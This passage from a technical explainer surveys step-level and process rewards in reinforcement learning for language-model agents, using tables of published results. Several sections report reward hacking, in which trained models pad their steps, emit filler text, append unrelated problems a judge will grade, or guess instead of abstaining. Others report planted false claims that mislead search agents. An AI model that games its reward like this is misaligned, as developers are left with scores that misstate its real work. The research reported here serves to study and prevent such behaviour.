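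Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts could consult labels from three AI models, so the researchers checked whether this had influenced them by having a separate group label 100 trajectories without the models' labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. Seeing the models' labels may have raised agreement a little, but the experts didn't just copy them, since their final labels matched each model's on only 67% to 72% of steps.

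The researchers then asked 20 models to label the same steps. They also measured how often each model found the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none. The table shows results for six of them.

| Judge model | Steps labelled correctly | First error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
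| Qwen3-30B, with thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The best model came close to the 84% reached by the separate group of people, so some of its errors may be on steps that people also disagree about. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. The small models did poorly. Judging by the label counts, marking every step correct would score about 60%, and seven of the 11 Qwen and Llama models scored below that.

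Finding the first error matters most for credit assignment, but it is harder than labelling steps in general, because later steps are easy to mark as wrong once a run has clearly gone wrong. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each benchmark, accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, compared with 4 to 13 for ordinary step labels. A typical trajectory in these benchmarks had at most 16 steps, far fewer than in a long software task.

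Both models whose errors the researchers analysed in detail were also biased towards +1, Qwen3-30B more so than Gemini. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as positive. The value of a search may only become clear several steps later, when the agent uses or ignores what it found. The PRMs in the data-analysis study erred the other way and penalised exploration, perhaps because they had no neutral label or because failed code looks worse than a fruitless search. A developer therefore can't assume that one correction for bias will suit every scorer.

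Bias matters more in training than random error, because random errors partly cancel over many rollouts. A judge that regularly approves pointless searches will teach the agent to make them. The best judge's error rate, about 18%, is close to the 20% of swapped labels that halved the Sokoban results, but the two kinds of error are too different to expect the same drop in performance.

Imperfect step scores can still help to choose among finished attempts. Given eight attempts per GAIA question, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking chose a correct one 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used step labels to choose among the attempts it judged successful. The percentages appear to come from a set of 53 questions, so the gain is about four questions, compared with one for Gemini. For both models, choosing by the share of positive steps alone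 did slightly worse than judging only success.

The share of correct steps can also mislead when comparing agents. Of the five models that produced the trajectories, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making many more mistakes. Rewarding an agent for its average step score would therefore encourage it to give up.

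## What step scores do inside reinforcement learning

A step score affects training only after the algorithm turns it into an advantage, and developers do this in several ways. Suppose a judge model scores each step of the four returns rollouts from 0 to 1, and rollout D repeats its search four times. The scores below are invented.

| Rollout | Step scores | Advantage from outcome only | Advantage from outcome plus average step score | Selective advantage |
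|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks, then answers yes | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | +1 | +1.42 | +1 on every step |
| B: guesses yes | 0.2 | +1 | +0.40 | 0 |
| C: looks up the order, misreads the date | 0.9, 0.1 | −1 | −0.62 | 0 on the lookup, −1 on the misreading |
| D: repeats a search | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −1 | −1.20 | −1 on every step |

Adding the average step score to the outcome reward gives totals of 1.9, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.925 and their standard deviation is 0.687, so A's advantage is (1.9 − 0.925) ÷ 0.687, or +1.42. A and B now get different advantages, and so do C and D. But each rollout still gets a single advantage for all its steps, so C's correct lookup receives the same −0.62 as its misreading.

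The last column uses selective advantage, a method from *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). It keeps a positive advantage only on steps judged correct and a negative one only on steps judged incorrect, and sets the rest to zero. If a score above 0.5 counts as correct, B's guess is not rewarded and C's lookup is not penalized, which fixes both faults of the outcome reward in this example.

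That depends on the judge marking B down for answering without evidence, which a scorer based on repeated continuation wouldn't do.

### Sums, averages and minimums

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps. With step scores, this makes length profitable.

| Attempt | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps at 0.9, five of them padding | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
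| Four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus five padded steps at 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

Padding a sound attempt doubles the sum of its step scores but leaves the average unchanged. If the attempt contains a mistake, padding raises the average by diluting the low score. Only the minimum stays the same in both cases.

*Stop Summation* proposes training on the minimum step score, in a method called PURE. The worst step's score becomes the return for that step and every step before it, and later steps get zero. This prevents padding but doesn't solve the credit problem, because C's lookup would get the same return as the misreading that came after it.

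The minimum step score is also sensitive to false alarms. If a scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good steps, a flawless ten-step solution has a 40% chance of receiving at least one low score, and a flawless 64-step run has a 96% chance. An agent that makes a bad search and then recovers also gets no credit for the recovery. The minimum therefore suits a mathematical argument, where one error can ruin the whole, better than a long agent task.

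### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some added rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds when the added reward is the change in a potential, a number assigned to each state:

added reward for moving from s to s′ = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel over a whole attempt, leaving the last potential minus the first. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the last potential must be zero for the guarantee to hold in tasks that end.

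For the returns question, the potential can be a rough estimate of the chance of a right answer: 0.70 at the start, 0.80 after the agent looks up the order, and 0.95 after it reads the policy. The potential is 0 at the end.

| Rollout | Added rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10, +0.15, −0.95 | −0.70 |
| B | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Every attempt loses 0.70 in total, however long it is, so the ranking of policies can't change, even if the estimates are poor. The lookup still gets an immediate +0.10, which can help an algorithm that credits steps separately. The advantages that Jia and colleagues proved to be safe step rewards have this form on average, with the reference policy's expected reward as the potential.

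The guarantee also means that these rewards can't teach the agent to check, because A and B remain tied. A shop that prefers A must add a reward that breaks the condition. In GRPO with one total per rollout, the −0.70 cancels out of every advantage, so rewards that meet the condition have no effect.

Raw step scores usually violate this condition. A correct step receives 0.9 no matter how many correct steps came before it, and nothing subtracts that reward at the end. An agent that opens the returns policy a second time could receive another 0.9, even though the change in potential would be zero. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that lacks the potential form may give a worse policy the highest total reward.

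Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, point out that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending, and that even a one-time bonus can change which route an agent prefers. They had a language model write reward functions for small agents in grid worlds. On a task with a key and a locked door, success rose from 2.3% without added rewards to 97.6% after the language model revised its reward function using results from short training runs. On a task with lava to avoid, its first reward function lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. The results show how much step rewards can help or hurt, though these agents were not language models.

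Designers of language agents have started using the potential form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that they use it or justify not using it. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using agent for the change in an estimated outcome score between two points, but acknowledges that the method as a whole has no guarantee because of GRPO's normalisation. According to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the changes over a response add up to one score for the finished response under GRPO. If that score isn't zero, it favours some responses over others and the classic guarantee no longer applies.

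### Gains for a search agent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, trained an agent called ReasonRAG to answer questions by searching a document collection. GPT-4o explored a tree of possible searches, extracts and answers for each question. Each step's score came from k continuations:

step score = average over the k continuations of (correctness × α^number of steps)

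A value of α below 1 favours short routes. The researchers turned the scores into 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better step. They compared this model's average score on five question-answering benchmarks with that of Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on final answers.

| Training | Questions used | Exactly correct answers |
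|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% |
| Imitating the preferred steps | About 5,000 | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3% |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0% |
| Search-R1, outcome reward | 90,000 | 32.8% |
| ReasonRAG, step preferences | About 5,000 | 34.4% |

ReasonRAG did slightly better than Search-R1 after training on about an eighteenth as many questions. The gap was much larger when both kinds of reward were tested with 5,000 training questions, where the step-trained agent scored 34.4% and the outcome-trained agent 21.3%. That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of step rewards, because the outcome-trained agent seems not to have learned much yet. It did worse than the untrained model, then gained almost 11 points from 5,000 more questions.

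The two methods differ in more than the reward. ReasonRAG learned from steps written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and it used DPO on a fixed dataset instead of reinforcement learning on its own rollouts. Imitating the same preferred steps gave only 23.9%, so GPT-4o's good examples alone don't explain the gain. But Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of scoring steps, because they didn't also train on pairs from the same trees ranked by outcome.

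Their score also wouldn't train the returns agent to check, because with α = 0.9 it would give B's one-step guess 0.90 and A's three careful steps only 0.73.

### Gains for a very small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

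| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The ten-point gap between the first and last rows is too large to explain by the choice of 1,319 test questions. But each row is a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The dip at a process weight of 0.1 could come from that variation or from a real conflict between the two rewards.

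Better answers did not come with better reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, GPT-4o judged 22% of solutions valid after process-only training and 40% after outcome-only training. Despite the penalty, the process-trained model's solutions also differed more from the reference length, by 6.5 steps compared with 3.6. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process rewards lead to more valid steps and more suitable lengths. The mixture with a process weight of 0.9 produced the most valid solutions, at 60%, and lost less than three points of accuracy.

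The experiment is reasonable evidence that accurate step rewards can help a weak model learn arithmetic, but only weak evidence about current agents that work for hours. A model this small often fails, so it has more to gain from partial credit than a model that already solves most of its training tasks. The process reward also relied on a worked solution to every problem, which developers rarely have for agent tasks. Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference between step and outcome supervision when they used a much larger model on the same benchmark.

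### How models exploit step scores

In both comparisons, the scores came from reference answers or calculations. Training against a learned scorer is riskier, because the model can learn to write text that the scorer overrates. *Stop Summation* and *ScalePRM* describe the kinds of overrated text that models learned to write in mathematics.

| How the scores entered training | What the model learned | Why it paid |
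|---|---|---|
| Sum of the step scores | To plan without solving the problem | Planning steps scored higher than solution steps |
| Comparison with the average score per step | To put the whole answer into one step | The comparison penalised answers with more steps |
| Minimum, with no verified answers | To write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing | The PRM didn't know that no solution would follow |
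| A judge's verdict on the full text | To append an unrelated problem it could solve | The judge graded the appended problem |
| Partial credit for the share of correct steps | To split simple arithmetic into many steps | Extra correct steps diluted the wrong ones |
| Step scores divided by the number of steps | To put the whole solution into one step | One correct step earned 1 instead of 1/n |

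In the PURE experiments, a process reward model (PRM) trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues scored the steps of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Summing the step scores failed fastest, with a collapse at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum step score instead, the best saved version averaged 49.3, close to the 48.3 from training on verified answers alone, and the model matched that method's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. But at training step 270 the model began to exploit the PRM, and its accuracy fell sharply while its step rewards rose.

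Supplying verified answers for a tenth of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. That is five points higher than with verified answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC 2023, a test with only 40 problems. The gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points in two other models are probably more reliable guides. According to *Logs of PURE*, the project's training records, the summed form was also stable when all 8,000 problems had verified answers, and the model reached 51.2, so enough verified answers can make up for a poor way of combining step scores.

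Verified answers don't prevent every collapse. In a run with doubled step scores, the answer checker began to accept long responses full of repetition. Training collapsed within five updates, and the PRM didn't help because its training data contained no such text.

Rahman and colleagues used a different kind of scorer, which explains each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model first exploited it by appending an extra problem to its solution. Within 50 to 100 training steps, two of their three scorers gave full reward, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

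Adding step scores to the verdict brought back padding. Their formula was

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. A failed solution with four correct steps out of five earns 0.32, and five correct filler steps raise that to 0.36. The model duly learned to lengthen its work, and one problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later on. Of the four ways the researchers tried to use their scorer, this one did worst. Selective advantage did best, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty for extra steps, solutions also grew under selective advantage, until the scorer could no longer find most of the errors.

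In the study's main result, a model trained with the scorer averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on verified answers. The run with the scorer used only its verdict and gave every token in a solution the same advantage. The result is therefore evidence that checking each step makes a judge better at grading whole solutions, but it is little evidence about whether to credit the steps separately.

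### DeepSeek's verdict, and what has changed

DeepSeek did not use process reward models to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives three reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, they are hard to label accurately at scale, and a learned scorer is prone to reward hacking, which takes more computation to counter by retraining. The third reason also applies to learned outcome scorers, which DeepSeek also avoided for reasoning tasks.

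Steps are easier to define for agents than for written mathematics, because each tool call and its observation form a natural unit. In written mathematics, developers can train a model to mark its steps, but a model that controls the boundaries can pad or merge steps, as described above.

Labelling has improved the most. Rahman and colleagues had a model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The votes agreed with the researchers' labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a mathematical solution, their best PRM scored 67.5 out of 100, while an earlier one from *Math-Shepherd* scored 31.5. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) say in *Save the Good Prefix* that step scores are still often noisy and hard to evaluate, and that this is why recent benchmarks focus on the first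 error.

Reward hacking is still a problem. Developers now know which formulas encourage padding and that a small share of verified answers helps, but the successful experiments here used models of at most 7 billion parameters and up to about a thousand updates. DeepSeek's complaint was about large-scale training, where a model has far longer to find a scorer's weaknesses. PURE's failure at step 270 suggests that the complaint still holds for a learned scorer used alone.

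### Using step scores without rewarding them

A safer approach is to let step scores influence which attempts the model learns from, while the outcome alone decides the reward. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the agent. They briefly train the first copy on step scores and have it attempt some tasks. They then discard the step scores, label the attempts with their real outcomes, and use the most successful ones as one-eighth of the second copy's training data. They repeat this cycle and keep only the second copy as the final agent.

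The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows average success over three training runs.

| Model and test | GRPO | GRPO with RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 68.5% | 75.0% |

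Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but success also rose with both of the other algorithms the researchers tried. Training a second copy takes extra computation, so they also ran a version in which that copy learned from outcomes. With the smaller model, this version reached 64.1% on WebShop, compared with 70.6% for RSPO. The difference suggests that the step scores led the agent to useful attempts it would otherwise have missed. Averaged over the three algorithms, the gains for the larger model were about half those for the smaller one.

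The researchers trained the scorer so that its step scores added up to the final outcome. When they then trained an agent on the step scores alone, its success on WebShop rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. An agent can therefore exploit a step reward even when that reward has the same goal as the outcome reward, because the scorer is only approximately right.

*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses step scores to decide where to sample more rollouts. On software tasks, its method, PATR, starts four attempts and scores the unfinished ones every 13 turns. It samples two different continuations of the most promising and stops those that score far below the rest or keep repeating an action. PATR then trains with GRPO on all the attempts, including the stopped ones, using ordinary outcome rewards.

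Branching also helps with credit assignment. Suppose the system branches after C's order lookup, and one continuation reads the date correctly while the other misreads it. If the group contains only these two continuations, their advantages are +1 and −1. Both share the lookup, so its reward and penalty roughly cancel, and the credit or blame goes to the reading of the date.

A 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with GRPO, 24.8% with random branching and 27.2% with branching guided by a PRM. About half of the gain came from branching alone. The other half amounts to 12 tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance, and other settings of the guided method scored between 22.0% and 26.6%. Step scores mattered more in FrozenLake, a simple grid game in which the scorer could measure the distance to the goal. A 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded there 66.5% of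 the time with GRPO, 56.3% with random branching and 75.8% with guided branching.

A poor scorer can still do harm by stopping good attempts or using up samples on bad ones. Li and colleagues note that their PRM may favour actions with long responses. Extra sampling from promising points also makes the group less representative of the policy's ordinary attempts, which biases the advantages somewhat. But high scores don't directly increase the agent's reward, so the agent has much less incentive to exploit the scorer.

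The same protection limits what these methods can teach. A lucky guess like rollout B's still earns full reward under both RSPO and PATR.

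## Rewarding search agents for using evidence

A search agent's trajectory contains every query the agent sent and every page it got back, so a program can check whether the agent saw the answer before giving it, without grading the agent's private reasoning. Most experiments of this kind train small open-weight models to answer factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The usual baseline is Search-R1, whose outcome reward requires an exact match with a reference answer, apart from details such as capitalization.

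### What outcome rewards do to searching

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with an exact-match reward and examined how the models searched on seven question-answering benchmarks. They counted three faults: answering without searching, repeating a query, and sending a malformed or empty query. About 23% of the smaller model's trajectories had at least one fault.

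| Model | Trajectories | Retrieved the answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | With a fault | 43.2% | 19.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | Without a fault | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | With a fault | 37.4% | 17.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Without a fault | 67.9% | 56.9% |

Part of this gap probably exists because hard questions lead to both faults and wrong answers. For example, an agent is more likely to repeat a query when the first one found nothing. Two-thirds of the smaller model's trajectories that never retrieved the answer had none of the three faults, so the faults don't explain most of its failed searches.

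To reduce faulty trajectories, Wang and colleagues trained the agent in two stages. The agent first received a reward of 1 if any page it retrieved contained a reference answer, regardless of its own final answer. It was then trained with the usual exact-match reward. The share of faulty trajectories fell to 7%, and the smaller model's average accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1. Adding the two rewards in a single stage gave an average accuracy of 35.0%.

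Training can make a search agent's answers more accurate without making them better supported by what it retrieves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, measured the share of correct answers that had appeared in something the agent retrieved. Search-R1 training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The share of correct answers found in retrieved text rose slightly on average, from 75.0% to 76.9%, but in the worst cases it fell from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue and from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

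### Why guessing pays

Outcome training has a clearer effect on whether an agent abstains when its searches don't find an answer. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) removed the passages that answered certain questions from the search corpus, so the right response was to abstain, which the prompt allowed. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

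The scoring rule explains the drop. Exact match gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining even when the agent's best guess has only a 1% chance of being right. The training questions were also all answerable, so abstaining never earned anything.

Charging λ for a wrong answer changes the calculation:

average reward for answering = p − (1 − p) × λ

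This is positive only if p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With λ = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the threshold is about 9%.

Ordinary GRPO removes this control. Suppose one rollout in a group of four abstains and the other three give wrong answers. With λ = 0.1, the rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The advantages are +1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for each wrong answer. They are the same with λ = 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. In a trial with λ = 0.1, the model soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

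Their full reward also depends on whether the agent retrieved the passage that settles the question.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly after retrieving the key passage | 1 |
| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Answers correctly without the key passage | 0.25 |
| Abstains when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.1 |

The model first imitates demonstrations of careful searching. It then trains with a reward that includes a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the key passage and the pages that lead to it.

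The resulting agent abstained on 37.6% of the questions with missing evidence, compared with 1.4% for a model trained on the same questions using exact match. On seven standard benchmarks, 47.1% of the answers it gave were right, up from 37.2%. Because it answered less often, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 36.5% to 34.9%.

It also abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was still there, so it was only modestly good at distinguishing them from questions whose evidence had been removed. The untrained model was no better. Some of the caution lost in exact-match training had therefore been indiscriminate, but the training didn't teach the model to abstain more selectively.

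### Separate credit for searching and answering

Liu and colleagues explain the loss of grounding by comparing the rollouts in a group that retrieved the answer with those that did not. Let n be the number of rollouts, h the share that retrieved the answer, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and Δ the accuracy of the rollouts that retrieved it minus the accuracy of the rest. Then

total advantage of the rollouts that retrieved the answer = n × h × (1 − h) × Δ ÷ σ

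This is the argument that outcome reward favours sound reasoning on average, applied to searching, and it has the same weakness. Suppose five of ten rollouts find the answer and three of those use it to answer correctly, while three of the other five guess correctly. Both groups succeed equally often, so Δ is zero and finding the evidence earns no credit overall. In the Search-R1 run, 38% to 51% of the search tokens leading up to the answer's first appearance came from rollouts that answered wrongly, so training penalised those searches.

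Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA) keeps the outcome reward and adjusts the advantage of each token:

new advantage = A + 0.2 × |A| × k × c

A is the ordinary advantage, and k is a coefficient between −1 and +1 that depends on the part of the trajectory. The last factor, c, runs from 0 to 0.5. For bonuses it is larger on tokens the model was unsure about, and for penalties it is larger on tokens it was confident about. No adjustment can exceed 10% of A, so a penalty can never turn into a reward. With A at +1 or −1 and c at its maximum, the new advantages are:

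| Rollout | Searches up to the answer's first appearance | Other searches | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the answer and used it correctly | +1.05 | +0.99 | +1.10 |
| Found the answer but answered wrongly | −0.95 | −1.02 | −1.10 |
| Answered correctly without finding it | (none) | +0.98 | +0.99 |

A lucky guess still gets 99% of its credit, so the method does little to directly discourage guessing. Liu and colleagues argue that the small bonus for a useful search matters because it is positive in both correct and incorrect rollouts, so it doesn't cancel out across a group as the ordinary credit can.

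| Model | Training | Right answers | Retrieved the answer | Right answers with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | 37.4% | 45.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GCA | 43.1% | 64.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Search-R1 | 46.3% | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | GCA | 52.6% | 71.9% | 94.1% |

For the smaller model, accuracy after retrieving the answer barely changed (66.0% and 66.2%), so the improvement came from finding the answer more often. The gains are large for such a small adjustment, but they are sensitive to the coefficients. The larger model's accuracy was 48.0% with coefficients a quarter smaller and 46.8% with coefficients a quarter larger, not far above Search-R1. Some of the 6.3-point gain may therefore depend on a lucky choice of settings.

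GCA counts evidence as found if the text of the reference answer appears in what the agent retrieved. This works well for names and dates but fails on questions like the returns example. The word "yes" appears in neither the order record nor the policy, and an answer of "no" would match any page that mentions November.

### Paying for the facts behind an answer

A more direct approach is to list the facts that support each answer and reward the agent for retrieving them. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that query a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry is a single fact, such as where a person was born. They write a simple question and replace the names in it with further questions, recording the facts needed each time. Every training question therefore comes with a list of supporting facts, so scoring needs no judge model.

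The total reward for a trajectory in their method, FoG, is

reward = 0.7 × answer score + 0.3 × (1 if a query returned the answer) + 0.5 × share of valid steps + share of supporting facts retrieved

If a question has three supporting facts, the turn that first retrieves one of them gets an extra 1/3. The two reward terms for the answer are the same for every turn. Not counting the term for valid steps, a correct answer from memory gets 0.7, while retrieving every fact and then answering wrongly gets 1.3. FoG therefore rewards finding the evidence more than answering correctly.

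The baseline, KG-R1, is another agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues also trained versions of their own agent without the evidence term or with a judge model's score in its place. WikiWebQuestions and GTSQA are sets of questions about facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph.

| Training | WikiWebQuestions, right answers | WikiWebQuestions, facts retrieved | GTSQA, right answers | GTSQA, facts retrieved |
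|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-R1 | 73.0% | 74.5% | 47.7% | 54.1% |
| FoG without the evidence term | 74.4% | 72.9% | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| FoG with a judge's score instead | 75.4% | 74.1% | 48.3% | 53.4% |
| FoG | 76.9% | 78.3% | 50.5% | 58.6% |

The second and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because only the reward differs. The evidence term added 5 to 7 points of coverage and about 3 points of accuracy, averaged over three runs. Rewarding evidence did not reduce accuracy here, perhaps because these questions are hard to answer from memory.

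Sun and colleagues also tested PoG, an agent that prompts GPT-4o-mini without further training. On GTSQA it answered 39.33% of questions correctly, but its queries returned the right answer for only 35.70%. So at least 9.2% of its correct answers (3.63% of all questions) never appeared in any observation. Since PoG had no reinforcement learning on this task, this result shows how readily a model answers from memory and doesn't measure the effect of outcome rewards.

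### Rewarding evidence only when the model needs it

Searching for something the model already knows wastes time, and an agent that always earns more for searching will do it anyway. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, reward reliance on evidence only to the extent that the model could not have answered unaided. This needs two estimates:

- b, the chance that the model would answer correctly without searching
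- d, the chance that its answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved text

The researchers carry out both tests on 300 calibration questions. They then train small classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal activations, so that scoring a rollout needs no extra answers. For correct answers, the rewards are

after searching: 1 + w₁ × d × (1 − b) − w₂ × (1 if the agent searched more than once)

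without searching: 1 + w₃ × b

Wrong answers earn less than any correct one, and malformed output earns least. Suppose w₁ and w₃ are both 0.5. If the model probably can't answer correctly from memory (b = 0.1) and relies on the search results (d = 0.9), a single search earns about 1.41 and answering from memory earns 1.05. If it probably can answer correctly from memory (b = 0.9) and would ignore the results (d = 0.1), searching earns about 1.01 and answering from memory earns 1.45.

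To test grounding, the researchers altered the relevant fact in the retrieved text. An agent that relied on its evidence should then have changed its answer. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

| Model | Training | Right answers | Kept its answer after the fact changed | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | 35.2% | 4.9% | 3.28 |
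| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-G1 | 45.3% | 3.4% | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | 41.7% | 4.6% | 3.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-G1 | 51.2% | 2.8% | 1.86 |

Search-R1 is a weak baseline here. The best competing method came within two points of Search-G1's accuracy at both model sizes. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model kept its answer 6.9% of the time, so by this measure outcome reward had already improved grounding. On 600 shared questions, 36.0% of Search-G1's answers were both correct and grounded, against 35.5% for an agent trained on scores from a GPT-5 judge. Search-G1's main advantage over that agent is its lower cost, since it doesn't call a judge for every rollout.

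The classifiers also go out of date as the model changes. By training step 150, the original classifier for b was no better than chance, so the researchers refit both every 25 steps.

Search-G1 would make the returns problem worse. A model that says "yes" without looking anything up is right for nine out of ten orders, so b would be about 0.9 and the guess would earn a bonus. The test for b can't tell whether the model knows an answer or is guessing a common one. The test suits stable facts with many possible answers much better than yes-or-no questions about a customer's records.

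### How agents can game evidence rewards

Rewarding only retrieval can teach an agent to retrieve evidence but neglect the answer. In the first stage of Wang and colleagues' training, accuracy peaked after about 50 steps and then fell abruptly, even as the agent kept getting better at retrieving the answer. They had to switch to an exact-match reward before the fall. Sun and colleagues tried rewarding the agent every time it retrieved a supporting fact. The share of queries that fetched a fact the agent already had rose to 29.4%, compared with 8.6% when only the first retrieval of each fact was rewarded, and the agent found fewer of the facts it needed.

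Rewarding the agent only once for each fact fixes the second problem. Ensuring that it retrieved good evidence is harder. A page can state an answer without supporting it, and many pages can repeat the same unsupported claim.

Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the search corpus and left the genuine source in place. Agents then gave wrong answers to 58–73% of the questions they had previously got right. Search-R1 was somewhat more susceptible than the model it was trained from. Adding copies of a true claim instead raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. An outcome reward therefore favours trusting repeated claims whenever those claims are true.

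The copies worked mainly by filling the top search results, so agents stopped before reaching the genuine source. Agents that retrieved it followed the copies 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% for those that did not. Overall, agents followed the copies 28.9% of the time after EchoSpec's training and 67.7% after exact-match training. Little of this reduction came from the rewards for evidence. Removing either the discount for unsupported answers or the retrieval bonus hardly changed the rate, whereas removing the demonstrations raised it to 69.4%.

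Real search results contain many copies too. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 trajectories from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao whose final answers had all passed a check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the answer cited several pages that traced back to too few independent origins, as when news sites reprint one press release. These answers would also pass a check that the agent had seen a page supporting its claim, unlike many of the web agents' hidden failures. The figure comes from one mainly Chinese service, so it may not hold elsewhere.

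Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 trajectories around a series of checks that stops at the first failure. The stopping point gives a label from 1 to 7, which they convert to a reward of (label − 1) ÷ 6.

| Label | First failure | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has no relevant citation | 0 |
| 2 | Only one source supports it | 0.17 |
| 3 | Several sources share one origin | 0.33 |
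| 4 | The answer ignores a conflict between sources | 0.50 |
| 5 | The answer overstates or understates what the sources agree on, or doesn't say which source holds which view | 0.67 |
| 6 | The answer weighs conflicting sources badly | 0.83 |
| 7 | None | 1 |

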